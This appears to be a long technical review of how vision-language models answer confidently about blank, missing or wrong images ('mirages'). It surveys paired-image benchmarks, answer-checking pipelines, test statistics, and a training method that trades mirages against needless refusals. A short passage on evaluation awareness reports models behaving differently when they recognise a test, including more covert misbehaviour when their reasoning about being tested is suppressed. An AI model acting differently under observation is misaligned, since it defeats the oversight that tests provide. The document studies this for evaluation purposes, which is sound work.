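The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* takes the average mirage score to mean that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance. The score doesn't show this, because a doctor who correctly guesses "pneumonia" from a patient's symptoms may still read the X-ray and change the diagnosis if it shows something else. To find out whether a model uses an image, a tester has to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

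Lotfinia and colleagues took 1,852 questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding and replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. Four of the eight systems used the image. They changed between 48% and 60% of their originally correct answers when the correct answer reversed, and between 18% and 26% when it stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-32B was one of the four, although it repeated 64% of its correct answers when given no X-ray. A model can therefore produce mirages and also use real images.

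When the new X-ray made their originally correct answers wrong, these systems still kept about half of those answers. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, ignored the images and answered "yes" to every question. Two of the eight systems were text-only models included for comparison.

How much images matter also varies between tests. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams, with and without the images. It sorted each model's results into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. Unlike B-Clean, this method keeps every question and shows when an image misled a model as well as when it helped.

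Removing the images lowered the six commercial models' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam. Based on the published averages, their mirage score would be over 90% on the physicians' exam and about 45% on the nurses' exam. The nurses' figures seem to come from only 36 questions, but the gap is large. An average mirage score for "medical images" therefore depends on the choice of exam as much as on the model.

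Noticing a missing attachment is also easier than judging a doubtful scan. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it received no image, 86% when it received a photograph of a cat, and 45% when it received random noise. A hospital that tested this model only with missing files would see it decline every time, and would not learn how often it answers from an image that shows nothing relevant, let alone from a slightly blurred X-ray or one that cuts off the edge of a lung.

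The models in the Mirage study date from 2025, and current ones are several versions newer, but later work confirms parts of the study. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 on illustrated questions from Polish specialist exams. The models got more useful information from the question than from the image, and they beat chance even when given only the answer options. GPT-5.6 was the only model to score above the approximate human reference, so a model can rely on text and still perform well.

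*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to the way models are trained and reports rates from 45% to 88% across ten base models given blank or wrong images. Neither study repeats Phantom-0 on the newest commercial models, so the 60% figure shouldn't be used as their current rate.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

An assistant can run the same comparison while it works. Members of the Mirage team built this into a system for heart tests, described in AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026). It has one specialist model each for ECGs, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans, and a coordinating program that checks their answers in three steps:

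1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the replies.
2. It sends the question again without the image, and flags the answer as a possible mirage if the model replies with similar confidence.
3. It combines the agreement between rephrasings with the difference that the image made. If the resulting score is low, the system declines or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the complete system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Asadi and colleagues, the specialist models alone produce mirages about as often as frontier models do, so the improvement comes from the check. They add that the check preserves diagnostic accuracy, but neither source gives a false abstention rate.

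That rate matters because a match between the two answers can mean different things.

| Answer with the ECG | Answer without it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Normal | The image changed the answer, though the model may have misread it |
| Normal | Normal | The model may have read the ECG or ignored it |
| Normal | No ECG is attached | The model notices missing files, so its first answer probably rests on the ECG |

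Suppose 70 of 100 patients have a normal ECG, the model reads all 100 correctly, and it always answers "normal" when the ECG is missing. A check that rejected every answer the model also gave without the ECG would reject 70 correct answers. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats a match between the two answers only as an indirect sign of a mirage.

Some models usually give the same answer with or without the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B's answers with the image matched its text-only answers 84% to 89% of the time. If a hospital rejected every matching answer from that model, it would have answers to at most 16% of the questions.

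MARCUS uses a graded score that also includes the rephrasings, so it may reject far fewer correct answers. Comparing the probabilities of each answer, as *Look Again Before You Abstain* does, should also help. If the ECG raises the probability of "normal" from 70% to 99%, it has provided evidence even though the answer is the same. A developer could then use past cases with known diagnoses to set the cut-off and count how many correct answers it rejects.

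The check needs at least four model calls per question, so a program could run it only on files that have passed the simpler test for a missing or empty image. Even together, the two tests would not reliably catch a scan from the wrong patient, because the model's answer could still differ from its image-free answer, just as it would with the right scan. To catch that error, the program has to compare the name or patient number stored with the scan against the patient's record.

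## Paired images in which one change removes the answer

A blank image is an easy test of whether a model notices missing evidence, because the model can pass by recognising blankness. In one experiment, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions shown with their proper images and to decline the same questions shown with an all-black image. Afterwards, the model declined every question with a black image and none with a proper one. But when it received a real image of the wrong thing, it answered as if it had the right one 91.6% of the time.

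A harder test keeps the question the same and changes only the part of the image needed to answer it. For example, a tester can photograph a milk carton with its date showing, then again with a thumb over the date. To pass, a model has to read the date in the first photograph and, for the second, either abstain or ask the user to move the thumb. A model that always answers or always refuses fails the pair.

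### Why pairs need a joint score

Test designers first used pairs to catch models that ignored the image. *NaturalBench* (2024) describes how people built pairs for an older dataset, VQAv2, by looking through up to 24 similar images for one that changed the answer to a question. Each image in such a pair settles the question, so these pairs don't test abstention.

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) paired multiple-choice questions with versions made unanswerable by removing the right option, substituting options from another question, or swapping the image. Its measure, dual accuracy, counts a pair only if the model answers the original correctly and declines the altered version. On the swapped-image pairs, LLaVA-1.5 had a dual accuracy of 0%, although it answered 68.8% of the originals correctly under a prompt designed to raise accuracy. That model is long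 out of date, but researchers still use the measure, for example in *Dr. No* (2026).

Separate averages for answerable and unanswerable questions can't replace a joint score, which measures how often a model handles both questions in a pair correctly. In one of Madhusudhan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 37% of the unanswerable ones. If those questions formed exact pairs, the model could have handled anywhere from none to 37% of the pairs correctly.

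A test also needs equal numbers of images that contain the answer and images that don't. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined models, including DeepEyes and CodeV, that zoom in on part of an image before answering. They replaced each model's first close-up with one that either contained the object in question or missed it. DeepEyes answered that the object was visible in 98.8% of the close-ups that missed it, while CodeV answered that it was not visible in 87.9% of the close-ups that contained it. Overall, DeepEyes scored 50.0% and CodeV 55.2%, close to what guessing would achieve. DeepEyes scored 73.9% on close-ups it had chosen itself, because most of them contained the object and it nearly always answered that the object was visible.

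### VB: small changes to a photograph and a question

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026), short for Visibility Benchmark, tests whether models can tell what a photograph shows. It has 100 families, each with two photographs and two questions. The photographs differ by one small change, such as moving an obstacle or stepping closer, and the questions make opposite claims. A family about a room number might look like this:

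| | "Is the room number visible?" | "Is the room number hidden?" |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the number | False | True |
| Nothing blocks the number | True | False |

Tripathi physically changed the scenes and photographed them again, so there are no editing marks to reveal the answer. For each question, the model must output "visibly true", "visibly false" or "abstain", and its confidence from 0 to 1. The model also gives a code for what limits the view, such as an obstruction or poor light. An assistant could use that code to ask for the right kind of photograph, but none of the published scores measures whether the code was correct.

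A right answer gets points equal to the model's stated confidence, a wrong one gets 0, and abstaining gets 0.25. The average of these points makes up 70% of the overall score. The rest depends on whether the model's answers follow the changes, whether its confidence is higher when it is right, and how well it judges what people in the photograph can see. The main results use three of the four combinations in each family, leaving out the one where both the photograph and the question have changed.

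| Model | Overall score | Abstentions (of 300) | Correct when it answered | Followed the image change | Followed the wording change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | 16 | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 14 | 80.4% | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.678 | 18 | 79.4% | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.625 | 78 | 85.1% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.570 | 18 | 68.4% | 57.0% | 67.1% |
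| Gemma 3 12B | 0.505 | 25 | 61.8% | 42.4% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.476 | 30 | 58.9% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.445 | 24 | 55.3% | 61.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.419 | 50 | 58.2% | 30.7% | 18.0% |

The last two columns cover only the families in which the model got the starting combination right. Six of the nine models followed a change in wording more reliably than a change in the photograph. Newer models may do better on both.

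All 300 main items are either true or false, so every abstention in the table is a false abstention. VB also has some items for which "abstain" is correct, but the main results exclude them. Those results therefore measure whether a model can judge visibility, but not whether it declines to answer when it should. A model that correctly reports that the room number is hidden might still invent one when asked what the number is.

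The scoring also discourages abstention. A model that always states full confidence does best by answering whenever it is more than 25% sure. On a true-or-false question, its best guess is at least 50% likely to be right, so it does best by always answering. GPT-5 therefore lost points for its caution. If a wrong answer lost more than about three times the points a right one earns, and abstaining scored zero, GPT-5 would score higher than GPT-4o on the same 300 items.

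Leaving out the fourth combination makes "true" the right answer for two-thirds of the items. A model that answered "visibly true" every time, with full confidence, would average 0.667 points per item, more than GPT-5's 0.622. With all four combinations, it would average 0.5.

### MM-AQA: altered exam questions and documents

MM-AQA, Madhusudhan and colleagues' test of damaged images and rewritten questions, has 1,137 answerable questions and 942 unanswerable ones. They used 22 kinds of alteration, chosen according to what each question needed.

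For university-level science questions, they damaged the image if it was essential to the question and otherwise rewrote the question. For questions about long documents, they removed, corrupted or contradicted the evidence the answer required, such as a number or a comparison, or changed the question so that it asked about a year the document didn't cover.

The wording of a rewritten question can show that it has no answer. In one example, the original question asks how fast the foot of a sliding ladder is moving, and the rewritten one refers to "Image 1 and Image 2" when there is only one image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on rewritten questions of this general kind far more often than on damaged images. As with the robot benchmark AbstainEQA, a model may be reacting to the wording, so keeping the question and changing the image is a stricter test.

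On the documents, the same model abstained 86.4% of the time when evidence was removed, 71.4% when it was corrupted, and 37.6% when a note contradicting the question was added. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. Their image results only partly fit this conclusion, because the model abstained least often on images whose decisive part was masked or cropped away.

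The contradictory notes are also a debatable test, because the original pages are intact and a reader might reasonably trust them over a stray note and answer the question.

Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar problem with retrieved evidence. They tested 20 models on VLM-DeflectionBench, which pairs the same 2,775 questions with different supporting material. When all the supporting material was misleading, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave a wrong answer 83.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 88.3% of the time, but also declined 41.7% of the time when it had the right evidence.

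### Adding a second model to check the answer

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone and in two multi-agent designs, where one copy of the model proposes an answer and another checks it against the evidence. In the sequential design, the checker either approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". In the iterative design, it can also send the answer back for revision, for up to three rounds.

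The table gives results for the exam-style questions under an ordinary prompt. The false abstention rates in the fourth column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Design | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alone | 1% | 0% | 61% |
| | Sequential | 83% | 50% | 38% |
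| | Iterative | 78% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | Alone | 5% | 1% | 68% |
| | Sequential | 62% | 22% | 54% |
| | Iterative | 46% | 12% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Alone | 4% | 1% | 50% |
| | Sequential | 56% | 29% | 36% |
| | Iterative | 70% | 37% | 34% |

The checker made every model decline far more unanswerable questions, but also many answerable ones. Some of those refusals prevented mistakes, since Claude got 39% of the answerable questions wrong without the checker. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude scores about −34 per 100 questions without the checker and about +6 with the sequential checker, which is slightly better than refusing every question.

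More rounds of checking didn't reliably help. Compared with the sequential design, GPT-5 declined fewer questions of both kinds and Qwen declined more of both, so the rounds mainly changed how often the models declined.

A method that used fewer resources worked at least as well on these questions. When prompted to list what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding, Claude declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and answered 64.3% of the answerable ones correctly. On the documents, though, the same prompt reduced correct answers from 67.3% under the ordinary prompt to 46.4%.

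### How to build a paired test

A developer can test an assistant with photographs from its intended use. For an app that reads dates on food, the procedure could be:

1. Collect questions that users ask, with photographs that settle them. Leave out questions that a model could easily answer from the wording.
2. For each photograph, take another with one change that removes the decisive detail, and keep the original as its answerable twin.
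3. Vary the kind of uninformative input. Use missing files, blank images, the wrong carton, blurred dates, covered dates and dates outside the frame.
4. Vary the output format, including every format the app uses.
5. Ask people who haven't seen the originals to answer from each photograph, and drop or mark the items on which they disagree.
6. Send each photograph in a separate conversation, using the app's own prompt, so that the model can't copy the date from the clear twin.
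7. Report the mirage rate, the false abstention rate, the share of wrong answers to answerable questions and the share of pairs handled correctly. Break these down by kind of input and output format.

The change itself can reveal that a question is unanswerable. If every photograph with a thumb in it is unanswerable, a model can pass by looking for thumbs. The tester therefore also needs photographs where the thumb covers a part of the carton that doesn't matter to the question. Zhao and colleagues included this control in their training data. They hid the object the question was about under noise or a patch copied from elsewhere in the image, then made the same edit in places where it left the question answerable.

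Output format should be tested separately because its effects are large and differ between models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an instruction to answer directly raised the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. When Miyai and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to questions whose right option was missing, LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.8%, but the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B's fell from 53.2% to 29.9%. The type of question also matters, as with the model that refused almost every question about missing photographs except those that required counting.

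### Confirming that the answer is gone

An edited image may still contain the answer. One MM-AQA edit, for instance, cuts off half the image from a randomly chosen side, which could leave the part that holds the answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues had two vision-language models check each altered item and rejected it if both gave a justified answer. This removes items that are still answerable, but it can also remove those most likely to fool a model, which makes the test easier. The researchers acknowledge that the checkers came from the same family of models as those they tested.

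Human review provides a more independent check. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 200 items from each half of MM-AQA and confirmed 98% of the unanswerable ones. Asking people to answer the question is a stricter test than asking whether it looks unanswerable, because someone may read a date that seemed illegible at first. As with VizWiz, the tester should also keep the vote counts.

Measuring how strongly the model relies on the image can't replace this check. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, hid the part of each image that a question was about. The confidence of an older model, InstructBLIP, fell more than five times as much as when they hid a random area of the same size. But the size of the drop was no better than chance at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a model can rely heavily on an image that lacks the detail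 it needs.

### What both error rates mean in use

Suppose a developer tests the app on 300 pairs of carton photographs. On the clear photographs, it reads 270 dates correctly, misreads 15 and declines to read 15, so its false abstention rate is 5%. On the photographs with the date covered, it declines or asks for another view 288 times and invents a date 12 times, so its mirage rate is 4%.

The balance will be different in the app itself. If 500 of its next 10,000 questions are unanswerable and the rates stay the same, it will invent about 20 dates, misread about 475 legible ones, and decline to read another 475. A developer who looked only at the mirage rate would miss most of these errors. But if half of the questions were unanswerable, the app would invent about 200 dates and misread only about 250.

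### How many pairs are enough

Even if the app invents no dates in 300 trials, its true mirage rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is

(1 − p)^300.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

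These limits assume independent trials. If the tester photographs 60 cartons and tries each in five output formats, the 300 replies are not all independent. If the model always succeeds or fails on all five formats together, the upper limit after a perfect result is about 4.9%. If the results across formats are only partly related, the limit is between 1% and 4.9%.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all versions of each kept together. For the carton test, the tester would repeatedly draw 60 cartons at random, allowing repeats, and see how much the mirage rate varied. This doesn't help after a perfect result, because every resample would also show no failures. In that case, it is safest to count cartons instead of replies. The paper also cites an analysis by Messing, which found that typical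 evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped questions and for comparing two models on the same questions. Suppose model A passes 15 more of the 300 pairs than model B. If they differ on only 25 pairs, with A passing 20 and B passing 5, the lead is very unlikely to be chance. If they differ on 135 pairs, with A passing 75 and B passing 60, the lead could easily be chance. The tester therefore needs the results for each pair as well as the totals.

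### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists two cues that can reveal a test: rigid formatting, such as multiple choice, and the model's memory of known benchmarks. An all-black image is probably another, since few users send one on purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that detects a test may behave well because of it, or badly because it expects no real consequences.

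*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased. That work didn't concern missing images, so it doesn't estimate how much recognising a test would lower a mirage rate. Testers can make recognition less likely by using ordinary photographs and the wording of real requests.

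Memorised answers are a separate problem. If a model saw the clear photograph of a carton in training, it may recall the date when shown the photograph in which a thumb covers it. The answer would look like a mirage, although the model did once see the evidence. The model could also have learned from a public test which photographs it should decline to answer about.

New items help with both problems, but they go out of date. Moratelli and colleagues kept only questions that four open models couldn't answer without supporting material, about 5% of the original set. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 27.0% of the remaining questions correctly without that material, and GPT-5 answered 23.7%. The researchers suspect the questions were in those models' training data, and they designed the selection process so that others can repeat it with newer models and sources.

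Photographing new cartons is cheap, so a developer can replace the pairs before each major release and keep them private. Running some older public pairs alongside them gives a rough check for memorisation. If people find both sets equally hard but the model does much better on the public pairs, it has probably learned something about the public test. Outsiders can't check the labels of a private test, so the developer could let an independent reviewer inspect them and publish each set after retiring it.

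## Training on blank and wrong images

A developer can also train a model on the kinds of input that these tests use. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues explain why ordinary training allows mirages, the failure that Asadi and colleagues named, and present a training method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). TIDE reduced mirages in all ten models they tried, but some of the trained models also declined to answer many questions that the images settled.

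### Why ordinary training allows mirages

During training, a vision-language model receives an image, a question and the right answer. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image. A model that uses the image can at best reach a loss of H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can at best reach H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The difference is

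H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q),

which is the information the image adds once the model has the question. If this is small, a model that ignores every image does almost as well in training as one that reads them.

Suppose the question is whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the answer is "no" for 99 X-rays in 100, and the X-ray always settles it. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores them does best by giving "no" a probability of 99% every time, and its loss is

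−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.056.

If half of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a model that ignored them would have a loss of 0.693, about 12 times its loss when only 1% do. Training therefore puts much less pressure on the model to use the images when the answer is easy to predict. A model that has learned to ignore them will answer "no" with 99% confidence when given a black image.

The argument shows only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training produces one. Ahmed and colleagues looked for supporting evidence by giving five models questions with and without their images. On scanned documents, the images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points, and 43% of responses without them mentioned needing the image. On medical exam questions, the figures were 1 point and 3%. This fits the theory, but the document questions were nearly all open-ended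 and the medical ones were multiple choice. Within each format, the relationship between the two figures almost disappeared.

Ordinary training also contains no missing or wrong images, so nothing in the loss affects how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that even a model that reads every real image perfectly responds to a missing one by averaging its answers over the images it has learned to expect with that question. The result is close to its answer for the most likely image. That would explain why models asked about missing medical images so often name a disease, if the images in their training data mostly showed one. However, the researchers assumed this averaging and did not observe it.

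### The contrast stage

TIDE has two stages. In theory, the first makes ignoring the image costly by comparing the right image with wrong ones for the same question. It starts from how much an image v raises the probability of the right answer a, compared with a blank image:

S(v) = log p(a|q,v) − log p(a|q,blank).

With one right image v₀ and four wrong ones, the loss is

−log [exp S(v₀) / sum of exp S(v) over all five images].

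The blank term is the same for all five images, so it cancels. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the right image and 0.1 with each of the four wrong ones, the fraction is 0.9/1.3 and the loss is 0.37. A model that ignores the images gives the right answer the same probability with all five, so the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is 1.61. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no model that ignores images can be optimal if training adds this loss to the ordinary one and the image carries any information about the answer.

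The experiments used a different contrast, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The researchers trained the model to match a numerical representation of the question to that of the right set of images out of five, without using the answer. They changed only the projector, the part that converts image features into a form the language model can use. They tried the contrast from the proof in a preliminary study, but it barely helped. The mirage rate fell from 75.9% before training to 71.8% after, according to a judge that saw only the replies.

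One reason is that the blank term cancels. The contrast teaches the model which image best supports an answer, but not what to say when none does.

### The decline stage

The second stage supplies the missing examples. The model sees each training question four times:

| Image | Reply that training rewards |
|---|---|
| The valid image | The right answer |
| An all-black image | A statement that the image is blank |
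| A wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray | A statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
| A wrong image from another domain, such as a scanned invoice | The same statement |

The loss is the average of −log p over the four replies. A model that ignores the image can't get a low loss, because the question is the same each time but the model has to answer in one case and decline in three. Even if all the refusals used the same words, its loss would be at least 0.56, which it would reach by declining with a probability of 75%. That is ten times the loss of 0.056 in the collapsed-lung example.

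The researchers made 12,000 examples from 3,000 questions and trained a small set of weights added to the language model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the decline stage took about half an hour on one graphics processor and the contrast stage a little over two hours.

### Results on ten models

The test had 1,000 new questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents, infographics, signs in photographs and video frames. Each question appeared with the same four kinds of image. Mirage rates are based on the 3,000 replies to blank and wrong images.

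Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. Training reduced mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Some of the test questions had links to earlier development work, but on the 288 that had none, the rates still fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%, so prior exposure doesn't explain the improvement.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times. The runs differed only in their random seed, yet the results varied widely.

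| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blank: mirages | Same domain: mirages | Other domain: mirages | All three | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% | 45.0% | 2.6% |
| Seed 0 | 1.1% | 35.4% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| Seed 1 | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 23.8% |
| Seed 2 | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 25.0% |
| Seed 3 | 0.3% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Mean of the four seeds | 0.4% | 24.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% |

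Most of the remaining mirages are on wrong images from the same domain, as they were in all 15 runs. A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, and it can easily tell an invoice from an X-ray. But to reject another chest X-ray, it has to compare the details in the question with those in the image. With seed 0, the mirage rate on wrong images from the same domain barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from the easier kinds of image.

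Some of these cases may be impossible to get right. "Is there a collapsed lung?" fits any chest X-ray, and nothing in the image shows that it belongs to another patient. Training a model to decline that question on one X-ray and answer it on another may only make it more hesitant about both. Ahmed and colleagues checked their 3,000 same-domain training pairs for wrong images that could answer the question and found two likely cases. But they looked for matching words and image files, which would miss this problem. In their preliminary study, the domains with the most same-domain mirages also tended to have the most false abstentions, and pathology and X-rays were high on both.

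Larger models produced fewer mirages before training. The mirage rate was 38.6% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and TIDE reduced these rates to 10.5% and 10.1%. False abstention rates after training were 6.5% and 4.6%, though each size had only one run. On wrong images from the same domain, the largest model improved only from 30.2% to about 26%.

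### Which stage does the work

The contrast stage alone made mirages more common. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

The decline stage alone did about as well as both stages together. On a separate development set of 500 questions, it had a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2%, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for the full method. On MMStar, an outside benchmark, the full method did slightly better, at 5.2% compared with 7.3%. The researchers tested the decline stage alone only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it isn't clear whether the other models needed the contrast stage. A developer could reasonably start with the decline stage and add the contrast stage only if it helps.

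These results also suggest that the lack of training examples with missing or wrong images matters more than the small reward for looking at the image. The contrast stage should make a model more sensitive to its image, but mirages fell only when training included examples of when to decline.

### How reliable the judge is

GPT-5.5 judged each reply using the question and a short caption for each image the model had seen. A reply to a blank or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image showed. A reply that described the missing subject as if it were present always counted as a mirage.

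Two people labelled 420 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the final labels was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge flagged 96% of the replies that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its mirage verdicts. Across the replies that the sample represents, the mirage rate was 39.0% by the judge's verdicts and 24.6% by the human labels.

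Much of the excess came from unreadable replies, which the judge counted as mirages and people put in a separate category. Counting these replies as mirages in both sets of labels raises kappa to 0.84. The judge was most reliable on blank images. On same-domain wrong images, even the two people disagreed on 46 of 140 replies.

The bias makes the absolute rates too high but has little effect on the comparison. On the development set, training cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.8% to 13.9% according to the judge's labels and from 39.4% to 11.8% according to the human labels, a reduction of about 70% in both cases.

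### Which training examples matter

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the decline stage on different mixtures of examples. The table shows results for one seed of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the development set.

| Training examples | Blank: mirages | Same domain: mirages | Other domain: mirages | All three | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
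| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Valid images with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and randomly chosen wrong images | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

Training on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate. Brief replies may be part of the cause, because the training answers were only a few words long and instructing the untrained model to answer directly has a similar effect. Developers who fine-tune a model on ordinary questions and answers should therefore measure the mirage rate again afterwards, even if they don't intend to change how the model abstains.

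As the previous section described, adding blank images to the training data fixed mirages only on blank images. Mirages on wrong images remained far more common than in the untrained model.

Ordinary refusal training didn't work either. It kept the valid images and added questions that no photograph could answer, such as who took it or what happened later. The mirage rate ranged from 77.3% to 80.7% across three seeds. The model had learned to recognise that type of question. For half of the test questions, it gave identical replies to the valid image and a wrong one from the same domain. Robot models trained on AbstainEQA failed in the same way. To teach a model to check the image, the training has to keep the question fixed and change the image.

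Randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. With two other seeds, the random images left slightly more mirages, but the difference was under 2 percentage points. This makes the method easier to copy, because a developer can shuffle the images in an existing dataset without searching for close matches.

### Inputs that the training left out

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar material by retraining the decline stage ten times, leaving out one domain each time. The average mirage rate on the omitted domain was 9.0%, compared with 45.0% for the untrained model. But the model retrained without pathology declined 59% of valid pathology questions, and the one retrained without medical exams declined 33% of valid medical exam questions. A developer who adds a new kind of image may therefore see more refusals before seeing any mirages.

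On MMStar, which was not used in training, the full method reduced the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2%. False abstention rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results are from the seed 0 model, which answered most often of the four, so models from the other seeds might have declined more.

The training used black images but never left the image out. Another benchmark, HallusionBench, includes 178 questions with no image. The trained model declined 45% of them and the untrained model declined none, so the training only partly carried over to missing images.

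Training also reduced the effect of output format. The instruction to answer directly had doubled the untrained model's mirage rate, but it raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. On blank images, however, the trained model's rate rose from 0.8% to 6.0%, so a program that requires short answers still needs its own check for blank images.

The researchers also damaged valid images. The trained model declined 63% of the time under heavy blur, up from 29%, and 67% of the time when the middle three-quarters of the picture was covered. Some of these refusals were probably right, but the researchers didn't check which damaged images still contained the answer. Training taught the model only two ways to decline, and neither includes advice such as steadying the camera or moving a thumb off the lens. Unlike TIDE, De Min and colleagues' method addresses that need by rewarding the model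 for asking.

### What the extra refusals cost

Average false abstention on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. Whether fewer mirages are worth that increase depends on how often users send blank or wrong images.

Take 1,000 requests and call the share with a blank or wrong image s. Using the mean mirage rates of 45.0% before training and 9.4% after, TIDE prevents

1,000 × s × (0.450 − 0.094) = 356s

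mirages. The number of additional false abstentions is

1,000 × (1 − s) × (0.148 − 0.026) = 122(1 − s).

| Requests with a blank or wrong image | Mirages prevented | Extra false abstentions | Extra false abstentions per mirage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 122 | 342 |
| 2% | 7 | 120 | 17 |
| 10% | 36 | 110 | 3 |
| 28% | 100 | 88 | 0.9 |

If 2% of requests have a blank or wrong image, the training is worthwhile only if a mirage does more harm than 17 needless refusals. An invented diagnosis may do that much harm, but an invented description of a shop shelf probably doesn't. The training prevents as many mirages as it adds needless refusals when about 26% of requests have a blank or wrong image. About 28% of the questions in VizWiz are unanswerable, but most of those photographs are blurred or badly framed, so TIDE's results may not apply to them.

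The calculation also assumes equal numbers of blank, same-domain and other-domain images, as in the test. If the program already rejects blank files, TIDE can only help with the two kinds of wrong image, where it lowers the average mirage rate from 30.6% to 14.0%. If 2% of images were wrong, the training would then prevent only about 3 mirages, with the same 120 refusals.

The seed matters even more. At 2%, training with seed 0 prevents about 6 mirages and adds 9 false abstentions, while training with seed 2 prevents about 8 and adds 220. But if the wrong images all come from the same domain, such as other patients' X-rays, training with seed 0 prevents less than one mirage.

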